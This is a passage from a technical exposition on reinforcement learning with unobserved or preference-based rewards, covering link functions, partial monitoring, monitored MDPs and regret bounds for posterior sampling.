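Counting how often each action wins does not help the learner estimate $x$. If the learner repeatedly compares the outcomes of safe and risky, the person prefers the risky outcome in 60 per cent of the comparisons, because that is how often Y occurs. This frequency depends on the dynamics and is the same for any $x$. A learner that favours whichever action wins more often would therefore take the risk even when X is worth 0.9.

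Longer episodes narrow the range for $x$ when one trajectory can combine several outcomes. With five steps, the learner can compare five Xs with three Ys and two Zs. The answer shows whether $5x$ exceeds 3, which is what the learner needs to know. However, a fixed horizon allows only finitely many different comparisons, so they always leave some interval within which $x$ can't be located. If the probability of Y falls inside that interval, the best action stays unknown. Skalse and colleagues likewise find that how much comparisons reveal about utility depends on the environment. In some environments, error-free comparisons determine the utility of every possible transition up to scale, while in others they determine little more than the order of the utilities.

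The problem can arise even without chance. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no method using only better-or-worse judgments of a language model's responses can always select the model that its developer would most prefer. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another makes small improvements on two other prompts. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the medical correction is worth 100 and the other improvements 0.2 each. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that when comparisons come from many people, populations whose welfare differs fundamentally can produce identical data.

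We could resolve the X, Y, Z case immediately by asking whether the person would rather have X for certain or a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Y and a 40 per cent chance of Z. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences between such lotteries determine the trajectories' total utilities up to a shift and a scale, which is enough to choose a policy. But the person then has to judge a probability distribution, whereas watching two trajectories only shows how each turned out.

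### How noise supplies the missing magnitudes

People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and a learner that knows how error depends on closeness can work backwards. The usual assumption is a logistic link function, also known as the Bradley-Terry or Boltzmann model:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}{1 - P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)}.$$

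A larger $\beta$ means the person answers more reliably. With $\beta = 2$, the two cases that error-free answers could not separate look quite different.

| Utility of X | Person prefers Y to X | Person prefers X to Z | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 55% | 86% | Safe |
| 0.3 | 80% | 65% | Risky |

After 100 comparisons of Y with X, the standard error of the observed frequency is at most 5 percentage points, while the two cases differ by 25. The learner can choose the action without knowing $\beta$. The log odds are $\beta(1-x)$ for the first comparison and $\beta x$ for the second, so $x$ is the second divided by their sum. If the learner also knows $\beta$, it can determine the scale of utility and therefore the size of the regret.

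Skalse and colleagues prove that, under this model and with unlimited data, comparisons of complete trajectories determine all the totals up to a common constant. Noisy answers therefore contain more information than perfect ones. This advantage disappears in practice as the person becomes more reliable. With $\beta = 200$, the person would get even the closest of these comparisons, Y against X when $x = 0.9$, wrong only about once in 500 million answers.

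The result also depends on the form of the noise. If the person answered wrongly 10 per cent of the time whatever the options, every choice frequency would be 90 or 10 per cent, and the learner could infer only the ranking. Learners that assume a link function, such as Dueling Posterior Sampling, get their utility magnitudes partly from that assumption, so a wrong link function gives wrong magnitudes.

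Whitfill and Slocum doubt that the logistic model measures importance. People almost always prefer a text without an obvious spelling error, and almost always prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model gives the two improvements similar weight. Whitfill and Slocum also object that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which is too few to estimate a frequency. This is less of a problem in a small Markov decision process, where comparisons of many different trajectories all give information about the same $SA$ utilities.

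Their alternative is to ask people how much money an improvement is worth. Five people gave more than 25,000 such valuations, and reported that each took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the valuations predicted unseen valuations with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This suggests the amounts are more than noise, though the test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label it had to predict. The participants also only stated what they would pay, without actually paying it.

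### Paying to see a number

An intermediate case, between seeing a numerical reward at every step and never seeing one, is a learner that incurs a fixed cost for each reward it observes. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study this case in *Active Reinforcement Learning*. Each observation is as informative as a free one, so the learner can still identify the utility. It must decide when another observation is worth the cost, and Krueger and colleagues find that calculating this exactly is intractable even in bandits. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, relate the problem to planning over states and posteriors together, which is also intractable to do exactly.

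Partial monitoring is a general theory of learners that do not see their own losses, and it shows how much this slows learning. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game with two tables, each with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. One table gives the loss and the other gives the symbol the learner sees. The learner knows both tables but does not see the outcome.

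One of their examples is a spam filter that can put an email in the inbox, put it in the spam folder, or ask the recipient. Misplacing an email incurs a loss of 1, asking incurs a loss of $c$, and only asking reveals whether the email was spam. Changing $c$ produces three of the four classes of game in the theory, and removing the option to ask produces the fourth. The third column shows how the minimax regret grows over $T$ rounds.

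| Class | What the feedback allows | Growth of minimax regret | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever happens | 0 | Asking is free |
| Easy | The learner can compare rival actions using feedback from those actions | √T | Asking costs 0.3 |
| Hard | The comparison requires feedback from some other action | T^(2/3) | Asking costs 0.7 |
| Hopeless | No feedback allows the comparison | T | Asking is impossible |

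"Rival" actions here are those that can tie for best. When asking costs 0.3, it is the best action for any email whose chance of being spam is between 0.3 and 0.7. The filter's close decisions are then between asking and not asking, so it can learn by asking when that costs little more than the alternative. When asking costs 0.7, it is never best, because choosing the likelier folder costs at most 0.5 on average. The close decision is then between the inbox and the spam folder, neither of which reveals anything, so the filter can learn only by asking, which costs at least 0.2 more on average than choosing the better folder.

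The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing the loss from asking questions against the loss from wrong decisions. After $m$ questions, the filter's estimate of the spam rate has an error of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so a wrong decision can lose about that much in every remaining round. The total loss is roughly $0.2m + T/\sqrt{m}$, which is smallest when $m$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$, and both terms then grow at that rate. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, while $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

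Bartók and others showed in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) that, apart from some degenerate cases, no other growth rate is possible in games with two outcomes. They soon extended the result to games with any finite number of outcomes, provided the outcomes are drawn at random, as *An Adaptive Algorithm for Finite Stochastic Partial Monitoring* (2012) recounts. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the classification for games in which an opponent chooses the outcomes.

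Later work extends the theory to infinitely many outcomes, provided that losses and observations are linear in an unknown vector $\ell$. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) proves the same four rates for random observations, up to logarithmic factors. Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025), in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, give an efficient method for losses that an opponent chooses. One of the games they consider closely resembles learning from preferences. The learner picks two options with features $\psi_a$ and $\psi_b$, incurs the loss of both, $(\psi_a + \psi_b)^\top \ell$, and sees only the difference, $(\psi_a - \psi_b)^\top \ell$. To compare this pair with another pair $(a', b')$, it needs

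$$(\psi_a + \psi_b) - (\psi_{a'} + \psi_{b'}) = (\psi_a - \psi_{a'}) + (\psi_b - \psi_{b'}),$$

and the right-hand side is a sum of differences that it can observe. The game is in fact easy, so relative feedback need not make regret grow faster than √T. But the learner in this game sees the size of each difference. A bare preference supplies that information only through a link function.

The earlier general method can be hard to run when each round comes with side information, such as the text of an email, because it has to solve an optimisation problem in every round and no efficient way to do this is known. Balagopalan and colleagues replace the method with simpler rules that keep the √T and T^(2/3) rates, assuming that the learner's set of models includes the true one.

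### Rewards seen through a monitor

Partial monitoring games have no states, so a learner cannot move to a state that gives better feedback. Monitored Markov decision processes allow this. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), pressing a button turns on a monitor that reveals rewards but imposes a penalty at every step while it is on. Optimism, a standard way to explore, can fail here. An optimistic learner assigns a small coin and a large coin the same value until it has observed their rewards. It takes the small coin because that one is nearer and ends the penalties sooner.

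*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) calls a problem solvable if the learner can observe every reward under some circumstances. If even one reward always stays hidden, the learner is not guaranteed to find the optimal policy. For such cases, the paper changes the learner's goal to finding the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value.

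Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, it seeks out rewards it has not yet seen. In the other, it exploits what it knows and assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. With high probability, its policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the new goal at all but

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{S A H}{\varepsilon^3 (1-\gamma)^5 \rho}\right)$$

steps, where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms, $S$ and $A$ count the joint states and actions of environment and monitor, $H$ is the maximum episode length and $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero probability of observing a reward. A monitor that works 5 per cent of the time makes the bound 20 times as large as one that always works. For a simpler bandit problem, they show that this dependence on $\rho$ is essentially unavoidable. In experiments the algorithm outperformed the previous best method in 43 of 48 test environments and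 performed about as well in the other five.

Finite-time guarantees are rare when rewards are hidden, but this one does not imply low regret against an agent with full knowledge. It allows a loss of up to $\varepsilon$ at every remaining step. More importantly, the cautious policy may be far from the best one. Suppose one route leads to gold worth 0.1 and another leads either to treasure worth 1 or to a snake, and the learner can never observe what it gains on the second route. The cautious learner takes the gold. If the second route leads to treasure, it loses 0.9 in every episode.

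### When nothing distinguishes two environments

The gold and treasure example is one case of a general fact. Suppose that two environments, $M_1$ and $M_2$, produce observations with the same probabilities whatever the learner does, and that no policy is good in both:

$$\big[V^*_{M_1} - V_{M_1}(\pi)\big] + \big[V^*_{M_2} - V_{M_2}(\pi)\big] \ge \delta > 0 \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

The learner chooses $\pi_k$ from its past observations, so $\pi_k$ has the same distribution in both environments. Averaging the inequality over that distribution and adding up the $N$ episodes gives

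$$R_N(L, M_1) + R_N(L, M_2) \ge \delta N.$$

For any algorithm, at least one of the two regrets is therefore $\delta N/2$ or more. If the prior gives each environment probability at least $w$, the Bayesian regret is at least $w\delta N$.

Suppose the learner knows that the risky action gives Y with probability 0.9 and that X is again worth 0.5, but gets no feedback on whether Y is worth 1 or 0. Playing safe loses 0.4 if Y is worth 1, and taking the risk loses 0.5 if Y is worth 0, so $\delta = 0.4$ and the regret is at least $0.2N$ in one of the two cases.

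Such a learner can still discover the dynamics. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) studies reward-free exploration, in which the learner explores without seeing rewards, then receives the true reward function and must return a nearly optimal policy. This can achieve low simple regret, but only because the learner is eventually given the utility and the loss during exploration does not count.

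A more lenient definition of regret can also give a useful guarantee. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) describes one that compares the learner with an objective it could achieve. This definition agrees with ordinary regret in trivial, easy and hard games. It differs only in hopeless games, where, like Bayes-optimal regret, it excludes losses that no learner could have avoided.

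### Imperceptible rewards

Regret can grow in proportion to time even when the learner knows the utility. In an example by Kosoy, the learner knows that a good state is worth 1 and a bad state 0, but it doesn't know which of two actions leads to which state, and no observation distinguishes them. Every mistake is reversible, but whichever action the learner takes at each step, it loses 1 in one of the two possible environments.

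Kosoy traces the trouble to rewards that depend on hidden labels with no observable consequences, and proposes defining reward on what she calls instrumental states instead. An instrumental state specifies how likely every future observation is under every possible course of action, so two states that no experiment could tell apart count as the same state and have the same reward. The reward function must be continuous. It must also assign a probabilistic mixture of two states the corresponding average of their rewards, because no experiment can distinguish the mixture from a lottery between the two states.

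A theorem in the post gives an equivalent but more practical definition. It requires an experiment that is certain to end eventually, and a bounded way of scoring its results, such that the average score equals the reward of the state in which the experiment began. The learner can therefore always estimate its reward, even if it cannot perceive it. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which metal each ball is made of without knowing which metal is heavier. It can find out by weighing one of each.

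The regret theorem needs further assumptions. The learner observes the state of the world and knows how reward depends on the instrumental state, so its uncertainty is about the dynamics. The expected duration of the experiment has an upper limit, $t_{est}$. There are no traps: the difference in achievable total reward between the best and worst starting states stays below some limit $\tau$ as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1. The algorithm is a form of posterior sampling that pauses after each episode to run the experiment. Its Bayesian regret satisfies

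$$\limsup_{\gamma \to 1} \frac{\mathrm{BR}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau + t_{est})\,D\,(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}} \le C,$$

where $D$ measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, $C$ is a constant that the theorem does not specify, and the regret is a weighted average per step.

The rate matches that of a hard partial monitoring game, where the learner also has to interrupt useful work to find out what that work is worth. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the learner effectively plans over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. Multiplying the average regret by this number of steps gives a total that grows as the number of steps to the power 2/3, up to a logarithmic factor.

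The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular value of $\gamma$. Before multiplying by $C$ and the other terms, the factor that depends on $\gamma$ is about 0.19 at $\gamma = 0.999$ and 0.024 at $\gamma = 0.999999$, so planning a thousand times further ahead reduces it only about eightfold. The limit also omits the regret from learning the dynamics. Kosoy notes that the proof contains a second term, of order $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$, which drops out because it vanishes faster. Its coefficient depends on the complexity of the possible dynamics, and the only general bound on that complexity is a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. In realistic models those numbers can be exponentially large, so the second term may be the larger one until $\gamma$ is extremely close to 1.

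## Posterior sampling when rewards are observed

When the learner sees a numerical reward at every step, posterior sampling can handle unknown dynamics and unknown utility together. Osband and colleagues trace the idea to a 1933 paper on what are now called bandit problems. Strens introduced it to reinforcement learning in 2000 as a heuristic called "Bayesian Dynamic Programming". In 2013, Osband and colleagues proved a bound on its Bayesian regret that holds at every finite $T$.

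### The algorithm

The learner starts with a prior over environments. In each episode it

1. draws one complete environment, with its dynamics and its rewards, from the current posterior;
2. finds the best policy for that environment by backward induction;
3. follows that policy for all $h$ steps;
4. updates the posterior with the transitions and rewards it saw.

It therefore chooses each policy with exactly the probability that the policy is optimal, given the data.

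In the X, Y, Z example, the safe action is worth 0.5 and the risky one is worth $pu$, with $p$ uniform and $u$ equally likely to be 1 or 0. The risky action is best in the drawn environment only if $u = 1$ and $p > 1/2$, so the learner takes it in the first episode with probability 1/4. The learner earns 3/4 × 0.5 + 1/4 × 0.25 = 0.4375 on average. A learner that knew $p$ and $u$ would average 0.5625, so the expected regret is 0.125, twice that of taking the safe action.

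In return, the learner gets information. Suppose it sees the utility of Y whenever Y occurs. If it takes the risk and gets a valuable Y, the probability that it takes the risk again rises to 3/4. If Y is worthless, that probability drops to zero, and if the outcome is Z, it drops to 1/8. Expected regret falls to 0.107 in the second episode. A learner that always plays safe loses 0.0625 every episode.

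Posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal, and it does not account for how many episodes remain. It would take the risk with probability 1/4 even if there were only one episode, when the information would be useless and the Bayes-optimal learner would avoid the risk.

In the machine example, posterior sampling avoids the greedy learner's mistake of never repairing. With a parameter of 1 for each outcome of a repair, the prior assigns probability 1/15 to environments in which repair is worth more than the 8 from running the worn machine twice. Posterior sampling therefore tries a repair about once in 15 episodes at first, and each repair improves its estimate.

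Step 3 is important in longer episodes because keeping one policy for the whole episode lets the learner carry out a plan that is rewarded only at the end, as in the combination lock. If the learner drew a new environment at every step, it could set out for a distant state and turn back halfway.

### Proof of the finite-time bound

Osband and colleagues prove that for any prior, posterior sampling has Bayesian regret of order

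$$hS\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)},$$

where $T$ counts time steps. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, so a policy's value lies between 0 and $h$. Let $M^*$ be the true environment, $M_k$ the environment drawn for episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ the best policy in $M_k$. There are $N = T/h$ episodes.

Regret compares $\pi_k$ with the optimal policy in $M^*$, which the learner never observes. The proof begins by removing that policy. Given the data from before episode $k$, the posterior is the distribution of $M^*$, and $M_k$ is a draw from the posterior, so the two environments have the same distribution. The best achievable value depends only on the environment, so its expectation is the same for both. In $M_k$, the policy that achieves it is $\pi_k$. Hence

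$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{M^*} - V_{M^*}(\pi_k)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{M_k}(\pi_k) - V_{M^*}(\pi_k)\big].$$

Expected regret equals the learner's expected overestimate of its own policy's value. In the first episode of the X, Y, Z example, a learner that takes the risk has drawn a $p$ of 0.75 on average, but the risky action is worth 0.25 on average, so the learner overestimates it by 0.5 on average. It takes the risk with probability 1/4, so the expected regret is again 0.125.

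The right-hand side concerns one policy in two environments, and the gap splits into one error per step. Write $r_k, p_k$ for the drawn rewards and dynamics, $r^*, p^*$ for the true ones, and $V^k_{j+1}$ for the value of $\pi_k$ in $M_k$ from step $j+1$ on. Applying the recursion for values at each step in turn gives

$$V_{M_k}(\pi_k) - V_{M^*}(\pi_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{h}\Big( r_k - r^* + \sum_{s'}\big(p_k(s') - p^*(s')\big)V^k_{j+1}(s')\Big)\right].$$

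The rewards and probabilities are those of the state-action pair at step $j$, and the expectation is over trajectories of $\pi_k$ in the true environment. Each term in the sum is a Bellman error, which combines the mistake about the immediate reward with the effect of the mistake about the next state. Only pairs that the learner visits contribute, so it can be badly wrong about the rest of the environment without adding to the sum, provided that its errors do not lead it there.

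To limit these errors, the proof draws a confidence set around the observed averages. Let $n_k(s,a)$ be the number of visits to a pair before episode $k$, which starts at time $t_k$, and let

$$\beta_k(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{14\,S\ln(2SAN t_k)}{\max\{1, n_k(s,a)\}}}.$$

The set contains every environment whose mean rewards are within $\beta_k$ of the observed averages and whose transition probabilities differ from the observed frequencies by at most $\beta_k$ in total. In each episode, the true environment lies outside the set with probability at most $1/N$. The same bound holds for the drawn environment, because the set depends only on the data and the two environments have the same distribution given the data. The expected number of episodes in which either lies outside the set is therefore at most 2, and these episodes add at most $2h$ to the regret.

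If both lie inside, their rewards differ by at most $2\beta_k$, and their transition probabilities differ by at most $2\beta_k in total. The next-step values span at most $h-1$, so the transition part of the error is at most $(h-1)\beta_k$. The Bellman error is then at most $(h+1)\beta_k$.

What remains is to add up $1/\sqrt{n}$ over all visits. If the learner updated its counts at every step, $n$ visits to one pair would contribute at most

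$$1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt3} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \le 2\sqrt n.$$

The total over all pairs is largest when the $T$ visits are spread evenly over the $SA$ pairs, which gives $2\sqrt{SAT}$. The counts actually change only between episodes. This costs an extra factor of $\sqrt2$, plus at most $2h$ early visits per pair with an error of at most $h$ each. Putting the pieces together, for $SA \ge 2$,

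$$\mathrm{BR}_N \le 15\,(h+1)\,S\sqrt{AT\ln(SAT)} + 2h^2SA + 2h.$$

Osband and colleagues state a smaller constant, $\sqrt{30}$ (about 5.5), with $h$ in place of $h+1$. But the end of their proof omits a factor of 2 from an integral, along with some smaller factors. These omissions don't change the order of the bound.

The proof does not require the learner to know the utility. An unknown reward only adds the term $r_k - r^*$ to each Bellman error. This term shrinks at the same rate as the transition error because each visit to a state-action pair yields one observation of its reward and one observed transition, so one theorem covers both unknowns at every $T$. With preference feedback, visits would still improve the estimated dynamics but would not guarantee an observation of the reward.

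The bound holds for any prior, however rewards depend on dynamics, because the proof uses only the definition of the posterior and standard facts about averages. But the bound does not improve when the prior is more informative, so it is the same for a learner that begins almost certain of the environment as for one that knows nothing.

### What the bound guarantees in practice

Osband and colleagues tested the algorithm on RiverSwim, a standard problem with six states in a row. Swimming left always works and brings a small reward at the far left. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the far right is much larger, so the best policy is to keep swimming right. They also tested it on random environments with 10 states and 5 actions, drawn from the learner's prior.

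The simulations compared posterior sampling with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm with a similar regret bound. UCRL2 keeps a set of environments that the data have not ruled out and follows the policy that is best in the most favourable of them. The table gives total regret over 10,000 time steps, from 20 simulations of each case.

| Environment | Posterior sampling | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 20-step episodes | 68.8 | 1,260 |
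| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random, 20-step episodes | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

Posterior sampling's regret was between 1/34 and 1/6 of UCRL2's. The random environments test Bayesian regret more fairly because they are drawn from the prior. However, their rewards are normally distributed, so they can fall outside the 0 to 1 range that the theorem requires.

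For RiverSwim with episodes, the bound above is about 924,000 at 10,000 steps. The learner could lose at most 10,000 over those steps, and its simulated regret was 69. The bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 150 million steps, or 7.6 million episodes. So although it is a finite-time bound with every constant stated, it exceeds the maximum possible loss for any run that the experiment could reasonably have included. Strictly, the bound also applies to average regret over the prior, whereas RiverSwim is a single environment chosen because it is hard to explore.

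### Why optimism lost more

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that the Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most twice the regret bound of any optimistic algorithm whose analysis follows the usual pattern, plus a small constant. The proof again uses the fact that $M^*$ and $M_k$ have the same distribution. Only the proof uses the optimistic algorithm's confidence sets, so the guarantee for posterior sampling holds even if the optimistic algorithm would take too much computation to run.

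They explain the difference in practice with an environment in which the learner has no choices to make. It first moves to one of many states at random. Half the states have reward 1 and half have reward 0, so the value is 0.5. Suppose there are 100 states and the learner has run 1,000 episodes, so it has seen each state about 10 times. An optimistic algorithm adds a margin of roughly $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.3, to the reward of every state, and estimates the value at about 0.8. But independent errors of 0.3 in 100 states largely cancel, so the average is uncertain by only about 0.03. An environment drawn from the posterior has errors in both directions, which cancel in the same way.

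In their computations, this excess optimism appeared both when only the dynamics were unknown and when only the rewards were unknown. An optimistic algorithm could in principle use a better-shaped confidence set. For linear bandits, however, finding the most favourable point in such a set can be NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known or expected. Osband and Van Roy suspect that Markov decision processes have the same problem.

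### The lower bound

No algorithm can have worst-case regret that grows more slowly than $\sqrt{hSAT}$. The reason is roughly as follows. Let one of about $SA$ state-action pairs lead to a good state slightly more often than the others, by a margin $\varepsilon$, and let the good state pay 1 per step until the episode ends. Each of the $N$ episodes tests about one pair, so each pair gets about $N/(SA)$ tests, too few to detect a margin smaller than about $\sqrt{SA/N}$. With a margin of that size, the learner misses about $\varepsilon h$ per episode, for a total of

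$$N \cdot h\sqrt{SA/N} = h\sqrt{SAN} = \sqrt{hSAT}.$$

If the special pair is equally likely to be anywhere, the argument gives a lower bound on Bayesian regret under that prior. Osband and Van Roy left open whether the same lower bound holds for the Dirichlet priors they study. An earlier paper claimed a higher lower bound, which would correspond to $h\sqrt{SAT}$ here. In *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) explain that its proof does not work and suggest that the claim is false.

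The bound of $hS\sqrt{AT}$ is therefore too large by a factor of up to $\sqrt{hS}$. For independent Dirichlet priors over transitions, Osband and Van Roy give a Bayesian bound of $10h\sqrt{SAT\log(4SAT)}$, which removes the factor of $\sqrt S$. They conjecture that the true order is $\sqrt{hSAT}$. The proof allows an error as large as $h$ at every step of an episode, but a learner that has already reached a worthless state can lose little more in that episode. The errors should then add up as independent errors do, in proportion to $\sqrt h$ instead of $h$.

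They tested the conjecture on chains of up to 100 states, with as many steps per episode as states, in which only going right at every step earns anything on average. They measured the number of episodes until average regret fell to 0.1. Doubling the length of the chain should multiply this number by 32 if regret grows like $hS\sqrt{AT}$, by 16 if it grows like $h\sqrt{SAT}$, and by 8 if it grows like $\sqrt{hSAT}$. UCRL2 fitted the first prediction, a variant of posterior sampling with Gaussian noise fitted the second, and posterior sampling itself fitted the third. These results are evidence from one family of environments, which was designed to be difficult, and do not prove the conjecture.

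For optimistic algorithms, a proof of the $\sqrt{hSAT}$ rate exists. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives the explicit worst-case bound

$$30L\sqrt{hSAT} + 2500\,h^2S^2AL^2 + 4h\sqrt{TL},$$

where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. The first term matches the lower bound up to that factor, and for large $T$ it outweighs the second. In a problem the size of RiverSwim with 20-step episodes, though, the second term is 72 million even with $L$ set to 1. An optimal rate in the limit can evidently coexist with a very long burn-in.

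### Tasks without episodes

A reset limits the damage from any one mistake to $h$. If the machine breaks for good, the learner gets another in the next episode. A continuing task has no resets, so regret bounds require restrictions on the environment. Many results exclude traps by assuming a finite diameter $D$, meaning that from any state, some policy reaches any other state within $D$ steps on average. The benchmark is then the best long-run average reward $\lambda^*$, and regret over $T$ steps is $T\lambda^*$ minus the total reward.

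The learner also has to decide when to draw a new environment. *Bayesian Optimal Control of Smoothly Parameterized Systems* (2014) proposed keeping the current policy until the data had grown by a fixed factor. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) exposed a flaw in that paper's regret proof, using an environment with one state and one action. Its reward is always 1 or always 0, with equal probability, and an episode ends when the total reward reaches 1 or after some maximum number of steps.

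Suppose an episode can last at most 10 steps. At the start, the true and drawn environments have the same distribution, so the expected difference in their average rewards is zero. The error in the proof was to conclude that the expected sum of these differences over all steps is also zero. If the true reward is 1, the first episode lasts one step, with an expected difference of 0.5. If it is 0, the episode lasts ten steps, with an expected difference of −0.5 at each. The learner then knows the reward, so later differences are zero. The expected sum is therefore (0.5 − 5)/2 = −2.25. The error is in the learner's favour here, but the sum would be +2.25 if episodes ended on a reward of 0 instead. Although the two environments have the same distribution at the start of an episode, the expected difference need not remain zero when multiplied by an episode length that depends on the true environment.

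Ouyang and others repaired the argument in *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) by ending an episode when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, or when the episode is one step longer than the previous one. The second rule sets a maximum length before the learner draws its environment, so the equal-distribution argument applies to that maximum. The difference between the maximum and the actual length is too small to change the rate.

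The resulting Bayesian regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is an upper bound on the span, the most that the starting state can affect an optimal policy's total reward in the long run, and not a horizon. Zhang and Ji (2019) point out in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* that the result assumes a single such bound holds for every environment the prior allows. *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adapts the algorithm to countably infinite sets of states.

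### Guarantees for a single environment

Bayesian regret gives some information about individual environments. Regret is never negative, so an environment with prior probability $w$ has per-environment regret of at most $\mathrm{BR}_N/w$. Osband and colleagues use a similar argument to show that, for any set of environments with positive prior probability, regret divided by $T^\alpha$ tends to zero in probability for every $\alpha > 1/2$. The factor $1/w$ does not appear in this limit, but it can be large. If $w$ is one in a million, the bound is a million times $\mathrm{BR}_N$, and with $\sqrt{T}$ growth it takes $10^{12}$ times as many steps to guarantee the same average regret. Under a continuous prior, each environment has probability zero, so the argument gives no bound for it.

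The equal-distribution step fails in a fixed environment, where the drawn environments may consistently make the best policy look worse than it is, and the learner may then neglect it. Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, address this by having the learner draw many transition distributions for each well-explored state-action pair and plan as though it could choose the most favourable one. The number of draws per pair is proportional to $S$, up to logarithms. They claimed a worst-case regret of order $D\sqrt{SAT}$ for continuing tasks, once $T$ is at least $S^5A$.

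Zhang and Ji reported a mistake in the proof of that claim, concerning how fast the observed frequencies of several outcomes approach their true probabilities, and warned that the saving of $\sqrt S$ might be lost. The 2022 journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, instead has a bound of order $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the same order as UCRL2's.

The missing $\sqrt S$ comes from the difference between a fixed value function and one that may depend on the data. Suppose we roll a fair 100-sided die 10,000 times and each face has a value between 0 and 1. If the values are fixed beforehand, the average value under the observed frequencies has a standard error of at most 0.005. If they are chosen after the rolls, with 1 for every face that came up more than 100 times and 0 for the rest, the error is about 0.04. A learner computes its values from its data, so the revised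 proof uses an error bound that holds for all value functions at once, which introduces the $\sqrt S$.

The same issue is a reason for some caution about the $h\sqrt{SAT}$ bound for Dirichlet priors. Its proof also multiplies the drawn transition probabilities by values that depend on the same draw. Osband and Van Roy argue that this dependence does not invalidate the proof, but the step resembles the one that failed, so the older bound of $hS\sqrt{AT}$ is more reliable.

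Agrawal and Jia's corrected theorem bounds regret with high probability in every environment with a finite diameter, but it assumes that rewards are known. They say the method extends to unknown random rewards by standard techniques. The simple form of the bound requires $T$ to be at least of order $S^4A^3$. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 for a problem the size of RiverSwim and $10^{11}$ for one with 100 states and 10 actions. The algorithm also widens the posterior considerably. With the constants in the proof, it divides the observed counts by about 2,500 for a million steps and a failure probability of 0.001. Agrawal and Jia are unsure whether the additional draws are necessary or only help the proof.

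The lower bound for continuing tasks is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. Zhang and Ji match it up to logarithmic factors with an optimistic algorithm that uses the order in which the learner visited states as well as the visit counts. According to Agrawal and Jia, this algorithm is inefficient to run because each new policy requires optimisation over a non-convex set.

Sampling algorithms have come closer to the limit in episodic tasks. *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (2022) presents an algorithm that needs only a logarithmic number of draws and has a worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{h^3SAN}$ over $N$ episodes, or $h\sqrt{SAT}$ over $T$ steps. This is $\sqrt h$ times the limit given above, because the dynamics may differ from one step of the episode to the next, so the learner has $h$ times as many probabilities to estimate. The rate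 matches the lower bound for this harder problem up to logarithmic factors. Goo and Hong (2026) claim that posterior sampling is minimax-optimal.

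## Posterior sampling from pairwise preferences

The regret bound of Osband and colleagues depends on the learner observing a reward at every visit. Dueling Posterior Sampling, an algorithm by Novoseller and colleagues, also uses posterior sampling but doesn't observe rewards. It observes every transition and learns about utility only from which of two trajectories a person prefers.

The algorithm builds on Self-Sparring, a 2017 bandit method by Sui and others. Self-Sparring keeps a posterior over the reward of each arm, draws several samples from it, plays the best arm under each sample and collects preferences between the results. Sui and others proved that its average regret tends to zero when every arm has an independent model. Novoseller and colleagues needed a largely new proof for reinforcement learning, because the learner chooses policies instead of arms, each policy produces a random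 trajectory, and different trajectories share many of the same steps.

### One comparison

For each comparison, the learner

1. draws two complete environments independently from its posterior, each with its own dynamics and utilities;
2. finds the best policy for each environment by backward induction;
3. follows each policy for $h$ steps, which produces two trajectories;
4. asks the person which trajectory is better;
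5. updates the dynamics from all $2h$ transitions and the utilities from the single answer.

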